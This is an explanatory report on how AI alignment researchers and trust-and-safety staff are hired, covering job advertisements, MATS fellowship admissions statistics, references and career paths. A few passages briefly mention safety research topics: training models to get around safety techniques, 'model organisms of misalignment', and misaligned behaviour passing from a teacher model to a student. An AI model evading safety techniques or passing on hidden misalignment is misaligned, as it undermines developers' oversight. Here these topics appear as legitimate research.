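# Where AI alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff are hired from

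## The two kinds of safety work and their hiring routes

Frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems, employ two groups of people who work on safety. Alignment researchers do technical research on how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Trust-and-safety staff write, enforce and improve the rules that protect people from harmful use of an online product.

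AI companies hire many alignment researchers through research fellowships and a fairly small social network, while trust-and-safety staff usually bring years of similar work at other technology companies. These hiring routes might explain any differences in which risks the two groups take most seriously, the vocabulary they use and how much they trust each other. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, since no known study compares the two groups inside AI companies. Most of the evidence is about related groups, such as fellowship applicants or trust-and-safety managers at social networks, so conclusions about AI companies are tentative.

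### An ordinary week

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes job descriptions for both groups that are specific enough to give a picture of the work. But they come from only one company, and they describe what it hopes for, which may differ from how its staff spend their time.

A *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at Anthropic builds and runs machine-learning experiments on the behaviour of powerful AI systems. Research topics include scalable oversight (keeping models helpful and honest even where they surpass human intelligence) and AI control (keeping a system harmless in unfamiliar or adversarial situations). Researchers also build "model organisms of misalignment", models with deliberate faults, to study how such faults arise. In the first project Anthropic lists, a researcher picks one of the company's safety techniques, trains a language model to get around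 it, and measures how well the model succeeds. If it succeeds often, the technique would offer little protection against a future model that tried the same thing unprompted.

Much of the week goes into code and discussion. In an older account, *What is it like doing AI safety work*, the researcher Ethan Perez splits a project into brainstorming, implementation and writing up. He spends about a month brainstorming, which involves reading, taking notes, talking to people and meeting weekly to discuss which directions look promising. He then gets the idea to run at all before moving on to the experiments. Perez had an academic advisor at the time, so his account partly describes university life, but it fits well with Anthropic's list of duties (scripts, experiments, figures and text for papers). The company was still advertising the job in nearly the same words in June 2026, in *Research Engineer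 / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), at $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

Anthropic calls its trust-and-safety department Safeguards. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the policy on how customers may use Claude, advises the people who train it, tests new models before release, and runs classifiers, models that flag rule-breaking as it happens. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

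Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) describes the job as "deeply operational". The analyst manages queues of flagged material, trains the partners who review it, checks the quality of their decisions and tracks how long cases wait. In a typical task, the analyst reads flagged content that fits none of the existing rules neatly, decides whether to act, and tells the policy team about the gap. The analyst also coordinates legally required reports to bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Anthropic warns applicants that they will regularly see explicit sexual material involving minors. The pay is $245,000 to $285,000, well below the researcher's but far above the low wages of the outsourced moderators who feature in most writing about this work.

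Other Safeguards staff work as investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they spot suspicious activity, work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, identify them. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and policies, and sometimes share the findings with governments or the public. They study real people who are misusing the product now, whereas alignment researchers often study failures they have had to produce in the laboratory.

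### Where the two occupations came from

Trust and safety developed inside companies. According to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, from the occupation's membership body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), almost no technology company had a dedicated team for it before the early 2000s. The auction site eBay was an early adopter of the term, which TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* dates to between 1999 and 2010. In *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, Guarna (2026) used internal and public eBay documents to trace how the firm gave up its founder Pierre Omidyar's ideal of a community that policed itself and became a centrally regulated marketplace under Meg Whitman. Guarna argues that the term "trust and safety" gave this change a moral justification by presenting corporate control of users as protection for them. Other platforms then took up the practice.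 Social media multiplied the work, because billions of public posts needed rules and people to apply them. New laws on copyright and on liability for what users post also added to the work, which is why some trust-and-safety teams began within the legal department.

Alignment research began mostly outside companies, in a small network of nonprofits, online forums and donors. The nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000, and the forum LessWrong from 2009. The rationalist community, a network of people concerned with reasoning well and with the risks of advanced AI, formed around LessWrong. Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its largest grant-maker in this area was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The field then gradually merged with mainstream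 machine learning. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI and universities, restated some of the field's worries as experimental problems. A 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers showed how to train a system from human preferences. Anthropic lists both papers among the research that its own work continues. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several safety teams at Google DeepMind, including ones for oversight and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings).

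These origins still affect who hears about the jobs. In *AI safety technical research*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, recommends the work as possibly among the highest-impact careers it has identified. People unfamiliar with the movement can find the same vacancies on company websites, but they are less likely to have spent two years preparing for them.

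### Pipelines and credentials

A recruitment pipeline is the usual sequence of courses, programmes, jobs and contacts that leads people into an occupation. In alignment research, it often includes a fellowship, which is a funded placement of some months where a newcomer does research under a mentor. Fellows often go on to a job. MATS, one of the largest fellowships, trains people for alignment, security and governance work. Its autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Each fellow was offered $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026).

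Companies run fellowships too. In one project by Anthropic's fellows, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when the two shared a base model, and misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way. A newcomer who finishes such a project can show employers a result, and their mentor can describe how the work went.

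Trust and safety has no entry route as standard as the one into alignment research. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) reports interviews with 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals, mostly mid-level or senior, conducted between June 2023 and July 2024. They came from a wide variety of backgrounds. People entered the field by accident in its early years and have done so more deliberately recently.

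A credential, in the broad sense useful here, is anything an employer accepts as evidence that a candidate can do the job. Credentials for these two occupations come in four kinds, which differ in who has done the checking:

- Certified: an institution has examined the candidate and awarded something, usually a degree.
- Demonstrated: the employer can inspect the work itself, in a published paper or a coding test.
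- Vouched for: someone whom the employer trusts gives a reference.
- Accumulated: the candidate has spent years in similar jobs, and earlier employers have in effect done the testing.

Real applications mix these kinds of credentials. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the MATS applicant yeedrag (2025) reported having to supply two references and then take a coding test and a work test, so the programme combined vouched-for and demonstrated credentials. The career of Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, is an example of accumulated experience. Klein worked on threat intelligence at Google and then built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Jacob Klein*.

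Formal credentials matter less in both occupations than an outsider might expect. Anthropic tells alignment applicants that they need no "formal certifications or education credentials", though the same page sets a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience as the minimum. The child-safety post has a similar minimum, and four of its six required qualifications begin with the word "experience". Shulruff and Menking note that trust and safety as a whole requires no formal education, training or licence. Recruiters may still prefer graduates of certain universities without saying so in advertisements.

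### How many people do each job

Trust and safety is a much larger occupation than alignment research, though nobody can say precisely by how much. TSPA's *About Us* gives a figure of more than 100,000 professionals worldwide, but no date or method. The association's broad definition of the field includes content review, policy writing, incident management, analytics, legal compliance and the engineering of tools.

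The number may be only a rough order of magnitude. In March 2022, UT Austin Computer Science (2022) gave the same figure, over 100,000, for content moderators alone, who review posts and remove those that break the rules. Yet most trust-and-safety professionals are not content moderators, according to Shulruff and Menking, whose definition covers only employees of a platform or service provider. If all these statements described the same population, it would have to exceed 200,000. More likely, the same round number has been repeated for different groups.

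*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives firmer figures, which seem to date from about 2020. It lists 15,000 moderators for Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by outside vendors, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 for Twitter. These three companies total about 26,500, so a world total of 100,000 or more is believable.

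The newest headcount for alignment research seems to be *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post from September 2025. It estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. A further 500 work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The author listed 67 active organisations, estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and calls the final figure "an intuitive guess".

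Readers of the post suggested that its count was too high in some ways and too low in others. One noticed an organisation that was listed twice. Another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team, which the author had entered as 30 people, was already above 40. A third pointed out that the author's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author also left out researchers who split their time between safety and other work. However, the post counted people in "technical AI safety", a somewhat broader category than alignment research, so it may overstate the number of alignment researchers. The author's model implied that the field had about 50 people in 2015, while a commenter who remembered that year guessed at most 30. At the 21% annual growth that the author measured, 600 people would have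 become roughly 750 by the end of 2026.

These numbers imply roughly 80 to 170 trust-and-safety staff worldwide for each technical safety researcher. The ratio inside an AI company could be very different, because many of the 100,000 trust-and-safety staff review posts for social networks and some of the 600 researchers work at independent research organisations. Neither count gives the size of Anthropic's Safeguards department or its equivalents elsewhere.

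### Roles on the boundary

Several jobs fit neither description well. AI ethics staff, for example, try to change a company's products to match its stated principles, such as fairness. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 of them in the United States, including engineers, product managers and researchers. The interviewees had little formal authority over products, and made the most progress when they could present an ethical concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. A trust-and-safety analyst who can close an account has more direct power, but over users rather than product design.

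Corporate security staff protect the company's networks, secrets and model files. Threat investigators in trust and safety use many of the same methods to stop customers from using the product to harm other people. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Klein's investigators also attack Anthropic's safeguards to find new ways around them, according to RSA Conference, which runs events for the security industry.

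Engineers who build monitoring tools are the hardest to assign to either group. Anthropic lists its *Software Engineer, Safeguards* job under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" and prefers candidates with a background in spam, fraud or abuse detection. These engineers build systems that pass suspicious activity to analysts, but they also watch for unwanted behaviour by the models and send patterns of abuse to the research teams, who use them in training. Anthropic has also advertised for machine-learning engineers in Safeguards to train the detection models. Its alignment researchers list "Safeguards Research" among their own topics, including automated systems that detect risks before deployment. An engineer could move between these posts without much change in daily work. The hiring department is probably the best guide to which group an engineer belongs to, since it sets the experience that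 candidates need.

Research on how trust-and-safety work relates to these other roles is thin. Shulruff and Menking call empirical research on trust and safety beyond content moderation "sparse". They discuss three recent interview studies, with 64, 20 and 19 participants, and mention AI platforms as a workplace only for the study with 20. Ahlawat and colleagues compared AI ethics with privacy, security and user-experience design, where researchers had already studied how staff with little formal power try to change a company.

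## Degrees, papers and fellowships as credentials for alignment research

A PhD is helpful but not essential for a job in alignment research. In its advertisement for the Alignment Science job, Anthropic asks mainly for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some contribution to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. Papers on machine learning or AI safety are a bonus. Anthropic conducts all the interviews in Python, so even a candidate with an excellent theoretical record must be able to program.

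A doctorate is one way to get much of this experience, since it involves several years of research and usually leads to papers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around January 2026, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd advised many people to stay at university and finish a PhD. He has found that MATS fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average. Hiring managers have also told him that they have money and vacancies but few good enough candidates. Safety teams have grown so fast that some managers have well over ten people reporting to them, so they prefer recruits who could soon lead projects. Someone who has run their own research for years may have an advantage, even without a doctorate.

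Anthropic does not seem to publish the degrees of its alignment researchers, so readers cannot tell from its job advertisements whether candidates with PhDs do better in practice. The fellowships that lead to these jobs provide more information.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic tells applicants to its four-month fellowship that they don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. Past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as computer science. The main technical requirement is strong Python skills, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice about the round that starts in January 2027.

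The programme is still hard to get into. For the rounds that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic listed the selection stages as an application with a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, then a research discussion. Kidd thought that the programme accepted about 2% of applicants. If that is right, the typical successful applicant may be far above the minimum.

Fellows choose a project proposed by Anthropic's researchers and develop it with a mentor, aiming to produce something public, such as a paper. Anthropic doesn't promise them a job, but tells them that doing well may show that they would suit the company. The fellowship therefore also lets Anthropic watch someone do research for months before deciding whether to hire them.

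More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. If all 200 count as past fellows, Anthropic has hired more than 70 of them in under two years, which is a lot for a field with perhaps 750 technical researchers worldwide.

Anthropic's earlier figures were higher. In the call for the 2026 summer rounds, it reported that over 80% of fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The 80% figure comes from a first cohort of only 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The newer figures could be lower even if fellows are just as successful. The share who joined should be lower than the share who received an offer, since some people turn offers down, and recent fellows have had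 less time to publish.

### Degrees among MATS fellows

MATS fellows are a similar mix of people with and without advanced degrees. About 15% have a PhD and about 20% have not yet finished a bachelor's degree, according to Kidd. That leaves roughly 65% with a bachelor's or a master's. The median fellow is 27, but ages have ranged from 18 to somewhere between 55 and 60.

The share with PhDs may have been slightly higher in the programme's early years. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 20% of the 72 respondents had a PhD, 40% had a master's as their highest degree and 40% had a bachelor's. But fewer than half of the alumni replied, and some may have finished a doctorate after leaving MATS, so the difference between 20% and 15% could easily be a measurement artefact.

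A PhD does not seem to give MATS applicants a great advantage. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants at doctoral level rising from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before summer 2026, well above the 15% that Kidd gave for fellows. The figures may not be comparable, because "doctoral" applicants could include people still studying for a PhD. The summer 2026 figure is 8%, but about a quarter of applicants are missing from that year's breakdown.

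### How MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026

Fellowships rarely reveal how they choose people. MATS is an exception, because a set of 31 statistical analyses of its admissions, dated 10 May 2026, is public. MATS (2026) used five cohorts of applications, mentors' ratings and alumni records to help plan the autumn 2026 round. The document is unsigned, and its technical notes mention a configuration file for Anthropic's Claude, so an AI model probably did at least some of the work. The summaries sometimes contradict the tables, which are more reliable. For example, one summary gives about 600 people in the final stage, but the table gives 804.

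Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Until then, each research stream (a research agenda led by one or more mentors) had reviewed its own applicants. The new process had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
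2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. Those with the best scores went through to the final stage.
3. Applicants chose the streams that they wanted to join. Mentors reviewed them, often with a work test or an interview, and ranked the ones they would accept. MATS made offers to the people at the top of these lists and put others on a waiting list.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

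| Point reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or other serious consideration from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Most of the rejected applicants were either cut based on the language model's scores (1,187 people) or left out by the mentors (another 615). Empirical research was by far the most popular track, with 1,683 applicants. Of these, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 3.8% of the 445 who chose policy and strategy. Many people chose several tracks and are counted in each.

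Mentors assess applicants in different ways at the final stage. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research project and present their findings. They may use any AI tools they like. A large group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere shares one application and uses a five-hour engineering test. Kidd prefers exercises that are close to the research itself, though they are harder to run than a standard coding test.

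Applicants had less freedom to use AI elsewhere in the process. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, they may not write any part of the application with a language model unless a particular test or form allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. MATS itself used language models to score the applications and recommend whom each stream should consider. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors almost never ranked applicants the model had recommended rejecting, but ranked only about 3% of those it had recommended considering. The model was therefore more useful for ruling people out than for finding the best, although its recommendations may have influenced some of the mentors' decisions.

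### The score for empirical research

For the empirical track, the score at the second stage combined three qualities:

Total = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself an average of three skills:

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance multiplier depended on how well an applicant's experience matched the streams that interested them. It was 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

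An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose two applicants are scored from 0 to 100 on each quality, and both have 80 for research skills and 90 for soft skills. Both also have 60 for machine-learning engineering, 80 for software engineering and 60 for mathematics, which gives them 66 for technical execution. One has already worked on AI safety research, so she has direct experience. The other is a trust-and-safety analyst who researched online fraud, which is classed in the model as distant experience.

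- Direct experience: 0.50 × 80 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 66 + 0.15 × 90 = 40 + 23.1 + 13.5 = 76.6
- Distant experience: 0.50 × 80 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 66 + 0.15 × 90 = 24 + 23.1 + 13.5 = 60.6

The analyst loses 16 points although the two have identical skills. He could not make up the difference by being a better engineer, because even perfect scores for technical execution and soft skills would bring him only to 74. With adjacent experience he would have scored 70.6, so his score depends heavily on how the model classifies his earlier work. An analyst who had studied how people get around an AI model's safeguards might well count as adjacent, or even direct, for a stream on that subject.

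MATS's actual totals range from 0 to 4, according to its *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*. If the scales convert directly, the experienced researcher would score 3.06 and the analyst 2.42. The 87 people who completed the five-hour engineering test averaged about 2.7, so the researcher would be above average for that group and the analyst below.

MATS also tells applicants that "prior AI safety experience is not required", which is true, but the multiplier gives a large advantage to people who have it. This is defensible, since the main programme lasts only 10 to 12 weeks and a fellow who already knows the area can start useful work sooner. But it may also lead MATS to favour people already in the field over equally able people from elsewhere, including trust and safety.

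### Whether the credentials predict good research

MATS could check its methods by comparing applicants' scores with what happened later. Many of these comparisons use a statistic called AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with a tie counting as half. A score unrelated to success has an AUC of 0.5, and a score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

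MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the coding test that MATS used in the three cohorts before summer 2026. Applicants with higher scores were a good deal more likely to be admitted (the test's AUC for admission was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78), partly because reviewers could use the scores in their decisions. But once the fellowship began, the scores had almost no relation to how mentors rated the fellows' work. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relation and +1 means that the best coders always received the best ratings.

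The data cannot show that coding ability doesn't matter in alignment research, because mentors rated only the applicants who got in. Suppose that MATS accepts applicants when their coding ability and their judgement about research add up to a high enough total. Weak coders then need better judgement than brilliant coders to get in. Among the fellows, coding scores might therefore have no relation to performance, or even a negative one, although both abilities help with the work.

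The same effect might explain why fellows with better coding scores tended to get lower ratings from mentors for "mission alignment", the degree to which a fellow shares the programme's purpose and its view of which risks matter most. The correlations in the three cohorts were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Perhaps strong programmers care less about the mission, or perhaps weaker programmers needed unusual commitment to get in. With about 60 to 70 fellows in each cohort, it is hard to tell.

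The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. This seems sensible for choosing among applicants who can already program well. It would be riskier to stop checking whether applicants can program at all, since the study has no data on how applicants with very low scores would have performed. AI coding tools may also change what such a test should measure. Kidd reports that some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews, because researchers use it constantly in their jobs.

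No other part of the application predicts mentors' ratings much better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding test with education, technical background and, for the two later cohorts, human reviewers' scores. Together these accounted for 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the first cohort, and 34% and 26% in the later two. Even these figures are probably too high. The later two come from fitting at least seven features to only 67 and 55 fellows, and with so few people, seven random numbers would be expected to account for more than a tenth of the variation by chance.

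Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of good work. Mentors scored fellows on expertise, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but the four scores tended to rise and fall together, so they may mostly reflect a general impression of each person. Mentors may also be inclined to rate fellows they chose highly. Some of the unexplained variation could come from noise in the ratings, and some from events after admission, such as whether a project worked out.

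Publications are a more objective outcome, and past success does seem to help predict them. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a reviewer's score for an applicant's publication record was the strongest single predictor of later papers in the two cohorts that had such a score. Models using all the available features had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. But MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, and one cohort had only 21 people, so the models would probably do worse with new applicants. The result also does not show whether the later papers were good.

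The summer 2026 score is harder to judge because mentors had not yet rated that cohort when MATS did the analysis. But it did predict which applicants mentors would want. Mentors ranked 29% of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, but only 1% of those in the bottom fifth. The AUC was 0.82 across all empirical applicants, which overstates how well the score predicted mentors' choices, because MATS had used the score to decide which applicants mentors would see. Among applicants who reached the final stage, the AUC was 0.68.

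MATS also looked for weights that would have predicted the mentors' choices better. The best ones raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, so the existing formula was close to what mentors wanted overall. However, the improved version gave no weight to machine-learning engineering, which makes up 17.5% of the existing score. Preferences also varied by research area. Interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on AI control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. Someone whom one mentor would reject might therefore be a strong candidate for another, which a single score doesn't show.

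MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the program's composite score with results on the five-hour test run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the 87 people who completed the test, the correlation was only +0.05. Scores on the coding test correlated slightly more strongly with the results, at +0.15, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true correlation could be zero or moderately positive. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so their scores were fairly similar, which makes any correlation harder to find.

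MATS concludes that it can at best identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine distinctions among the strongest are largely guesswork. The second claim has good support. The first is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that mentors do not want to work with low-scoring applicants, and nobody has seen how those applicants would have done as fellows.

### Whether fellowships make a difference

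Fellowships often advertise how many of their alumni go on to work in AI safety. MATS puts the figure at 75% for those who took part before 2026, but this does not show how many would have done so anyway. MATS accepts about 6% of applicants and favours those with research skills and relevant experience, who are also the most likely to find a safety job without help. The high figure could largely be due to whom MATS selects rather than what the fellowship does for them.

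Critics argue that the field has spent tens of millions of dollars on fellowships without measuring their effects. None of the main programmes seems to have published a comparison of its fellows with rejected applicants. Most of the available evidence comes from asking alumni. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this figure combines the two answers. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into alignment research.

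MATS later asked alumni how the programme had helped them. In their replies, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. Replying was voluntary, and alumni with successful careers were probably more likely to do so. The answers suggest that having MATS on a résumé may matter almost as much as learning new skills, but they cannot show how much either changed anyone's career.

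Critics also point out that a fellowship can help someone get a job without helping the field, if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken that job. Measuring this would require asking employers who else was available, which programmes do not seem to have done.

A fairly cheap study could answer part of the question. Fellowships already have scores for the people they reject, and those just below the cut-off are probably similar to those just above it. A researcher could look up both groups 18 months later and compare how many were working in AI safety. For the summer 2026 round, the study could compare the 126 people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list, because mentors wanted to work with all of them. With so few people, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20 percentage points, though combining several rounds or programmes could help it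 detect smaller ones. Some people on the waiting list might also have joined another fellowship or got a place later. The result would apply mainly to people near the cut-off, and a fellowship might have a very different effect on its best participants.

MATS replies that this debate partly misunderstands its purpose. Its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as quickly as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. It picks the strongest applicants and assumes they would take a better opportunity if they had one. Speed matters to MATS because it thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away. In the 2024 survey, 24% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by at least a month, and 10% said by more than six months.

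MATS also objects to choosing fellows at random, which would give the clearest evidence. Mentors are volunteers, and the best of them want to choose whom they work with. If MATS assigned them weaker fellows, it might waste their time or lose them. The results would also be slow, since the most important outcomes often appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. Some of these outcomes are too rare to show up in an average, yet one new organisation could matter more than dozens of ordinary job placements. According to MATS, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, believes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

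These are good reasons not to assign places at random, but they do not apply to a study of past applicants, which would require nothing from mentors and would not change who gets in. The study could also compare how long fellows and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job. MATS has published far more about its selection than most fellowships have, and it probably already has most of the data it would need.

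Employers have less reason to care whether a fellowship teaches its fellows anything, because it could still save a hiring manager a lot of searching by picking out capable researchers. But applications are a weak guide to later performance, so getting into MATS should count for less than what a fellow does there. Kidd similarly warns applicants that a place looks good on a résumé but in many cases will not be enough to get a job unless the fellow also produces strong research.

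## Personal networks and references in alignment hiring

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from organizations across the alignment field, including AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most worked on technical safety. Teichman concluded that employers learn far more from working with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

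Managers look for people who can choose a sensible question and make progress on it with little guidance, mainly because supervisors are scarce. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, and nobody has time to spare for a recruit who needs constant help.

Those abilities are hard for outsiders to see. Interviewees cared most about "research taste", which means spotting promising directions, keeping a project to a manageable size and deciding what to do first. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down or teach from a text. An hour's interview gives a candidate little chance to show it. A mentor knows who had the idea for a five-author paper and how often the mentor had to rescue the project, but readers of the paper can't tell.

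Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references ("every professor says their students are brilliant") but a lot to evaluations from known AI safety researchers, because they had some idea how to interpret those researchers' praise. Some employers thought that a three-month fellowship was often too short for a mentor to tell whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people.

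AI companies also hire people they know by moving their own engineers into safety work. These engineers already understand the company's systems, so they get most of the jobs that involve building safety techniques into products. Fellows from outside have a better chance at research jobs.

Teichman describes the findings as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't count how many interviewees held each view. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because a mentor's reference is one benefit of its fellowship. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 people said such a reference was one of the ways the programme had helped them.

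But the account is believable given how many people now want these jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is around three times the estimated number of technical safety researchers worldwide. Many of these fellows will have similar courses and projects on their résumés, so a hiring manager needs another way to choose between them.

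### References among MATS applicants

The best figures on references come from MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, though they cover entry to a fellowship rather than a job. Applicants for summer 2026 could name up to two referees, and MATS used an AI model to sort the referees by type. Mentors could read the references at the final stage. Of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, 49 (19.6%) were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants.

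This comparison exaggerates the difference. The other applicants include 412 people with no categorised reference, and mentors ranked only three of them. Applicants whom MATS rejected early often never got as far as giving references, so a missing reference was often a result of rejection and not a cause. It is fairer to leave these people out:

| Applicants | Number | Ranked by a stream | Share |
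|---|---|---|---|
| Referee at an AI safety organisation | 250 | 49 | 19.6% |
| All others | 1,953 | 140 | 7.2% |
| Others with no categorised reference | 412 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Others with at least one categorised reference | 1,541 | 137 | 8.9% |

The gap shrank from 12.4 percentage points to 10.7. Applicants with an AI safety referee were still about twice as likely to appear on a mentor's list.

Some of the remaining gap probably has little to do with the reference itself. People who know someone at an AI safety organisation have often worked on AI safety themselves, and MATS's scoring formula rewarded relevant experience directly. Applicants with two referees also did better than those with one (11.5% compared with 6.6%), and they had two chances to name someone from the field.

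However, the advantage persisted after MATS had removed the weaker applicants. Among empirical applicants at the final stage, having an AI safety referee predicted mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.57. For a yes-or-no feature, this means that applicants whom mentors ranked were about 14 percentage points more likely to have such a referee than those they did not rank.

Referees from outside AI seemed to help less. Mentors ranked 13 (4.4%) of the 296 applicants with a referee in "other industry", compared with 10.4% of all applicants with a categorised reference. These applicants may also have had less research experience, which could explain the difference. The "other industry" category would probably include a trust-and-safety manager at a dating site.

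It is much less clear whether a referee in the field predicts good research. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the previous cohort. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee an average rating of 7.65, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10, and gave the other 54 an average of 7.31. Fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning were rated lower than those without one (7.18 against 7.67), although applicants with that kind of referee were more likely than average to be on a mentor's list in 2026. The groups are small enough that both differences could be due to chance.

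MATS also checked whether knowing about a fellow's AI safety referee would have improved its predictions of mentors' ratings. For 59 fellows, application reviewers' scores accounted for 18.3% of the variation in those ratings, and adding information about the referee left that figure unchanged. The reviewers had already scored each applicant's motivation to work on AI safety, so they may have picked up much of the same information.

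These figures are a weak test of what employers told Teichman. MATS recorded where the referees worked, but the employers cared about who the referee was and how strongly they recommended the candidate. In the figures, a lukewarm letter from an AI safety organisation counts the same as an enthusiastic one. Applicants without a useful connection may also have needed to be better in other ways to get in, which would hide some of the value of a reference. A better test would compare what referees wrote with how the fellows performed, but MATS does not seem to have published such a comparison.

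### From forum to job

Years before they applied for a job, many researchers had already met people in the field who could give them a good reference. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, includes career stories from people who now work on AI safety, and several of them followed a similar path.

People often find their way into the alignment community through reading. Neel Nanda read the online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through it. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, was in his first week at university in 2015 when someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI.

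Student groups and courses introduce people interested in alignment to one another. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety team and made most of his close friends there. Gabriel Wu, also at Harvard, began with a weekly discussion of existential risk among seven to ten people in a dining hall. Other students encouraged him to apply for programmes, and he later became director of the student team.

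Conferences, retreats and careers calls put students in touch with possible employers. Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, at a student retreat, and thinks a conversation they had in a hot tub was probably decisive in getting Kaufman his current job. Nanda had a call with 80,000 Hours, which offered introductions to people doing alignment work, some of them at AI companies.

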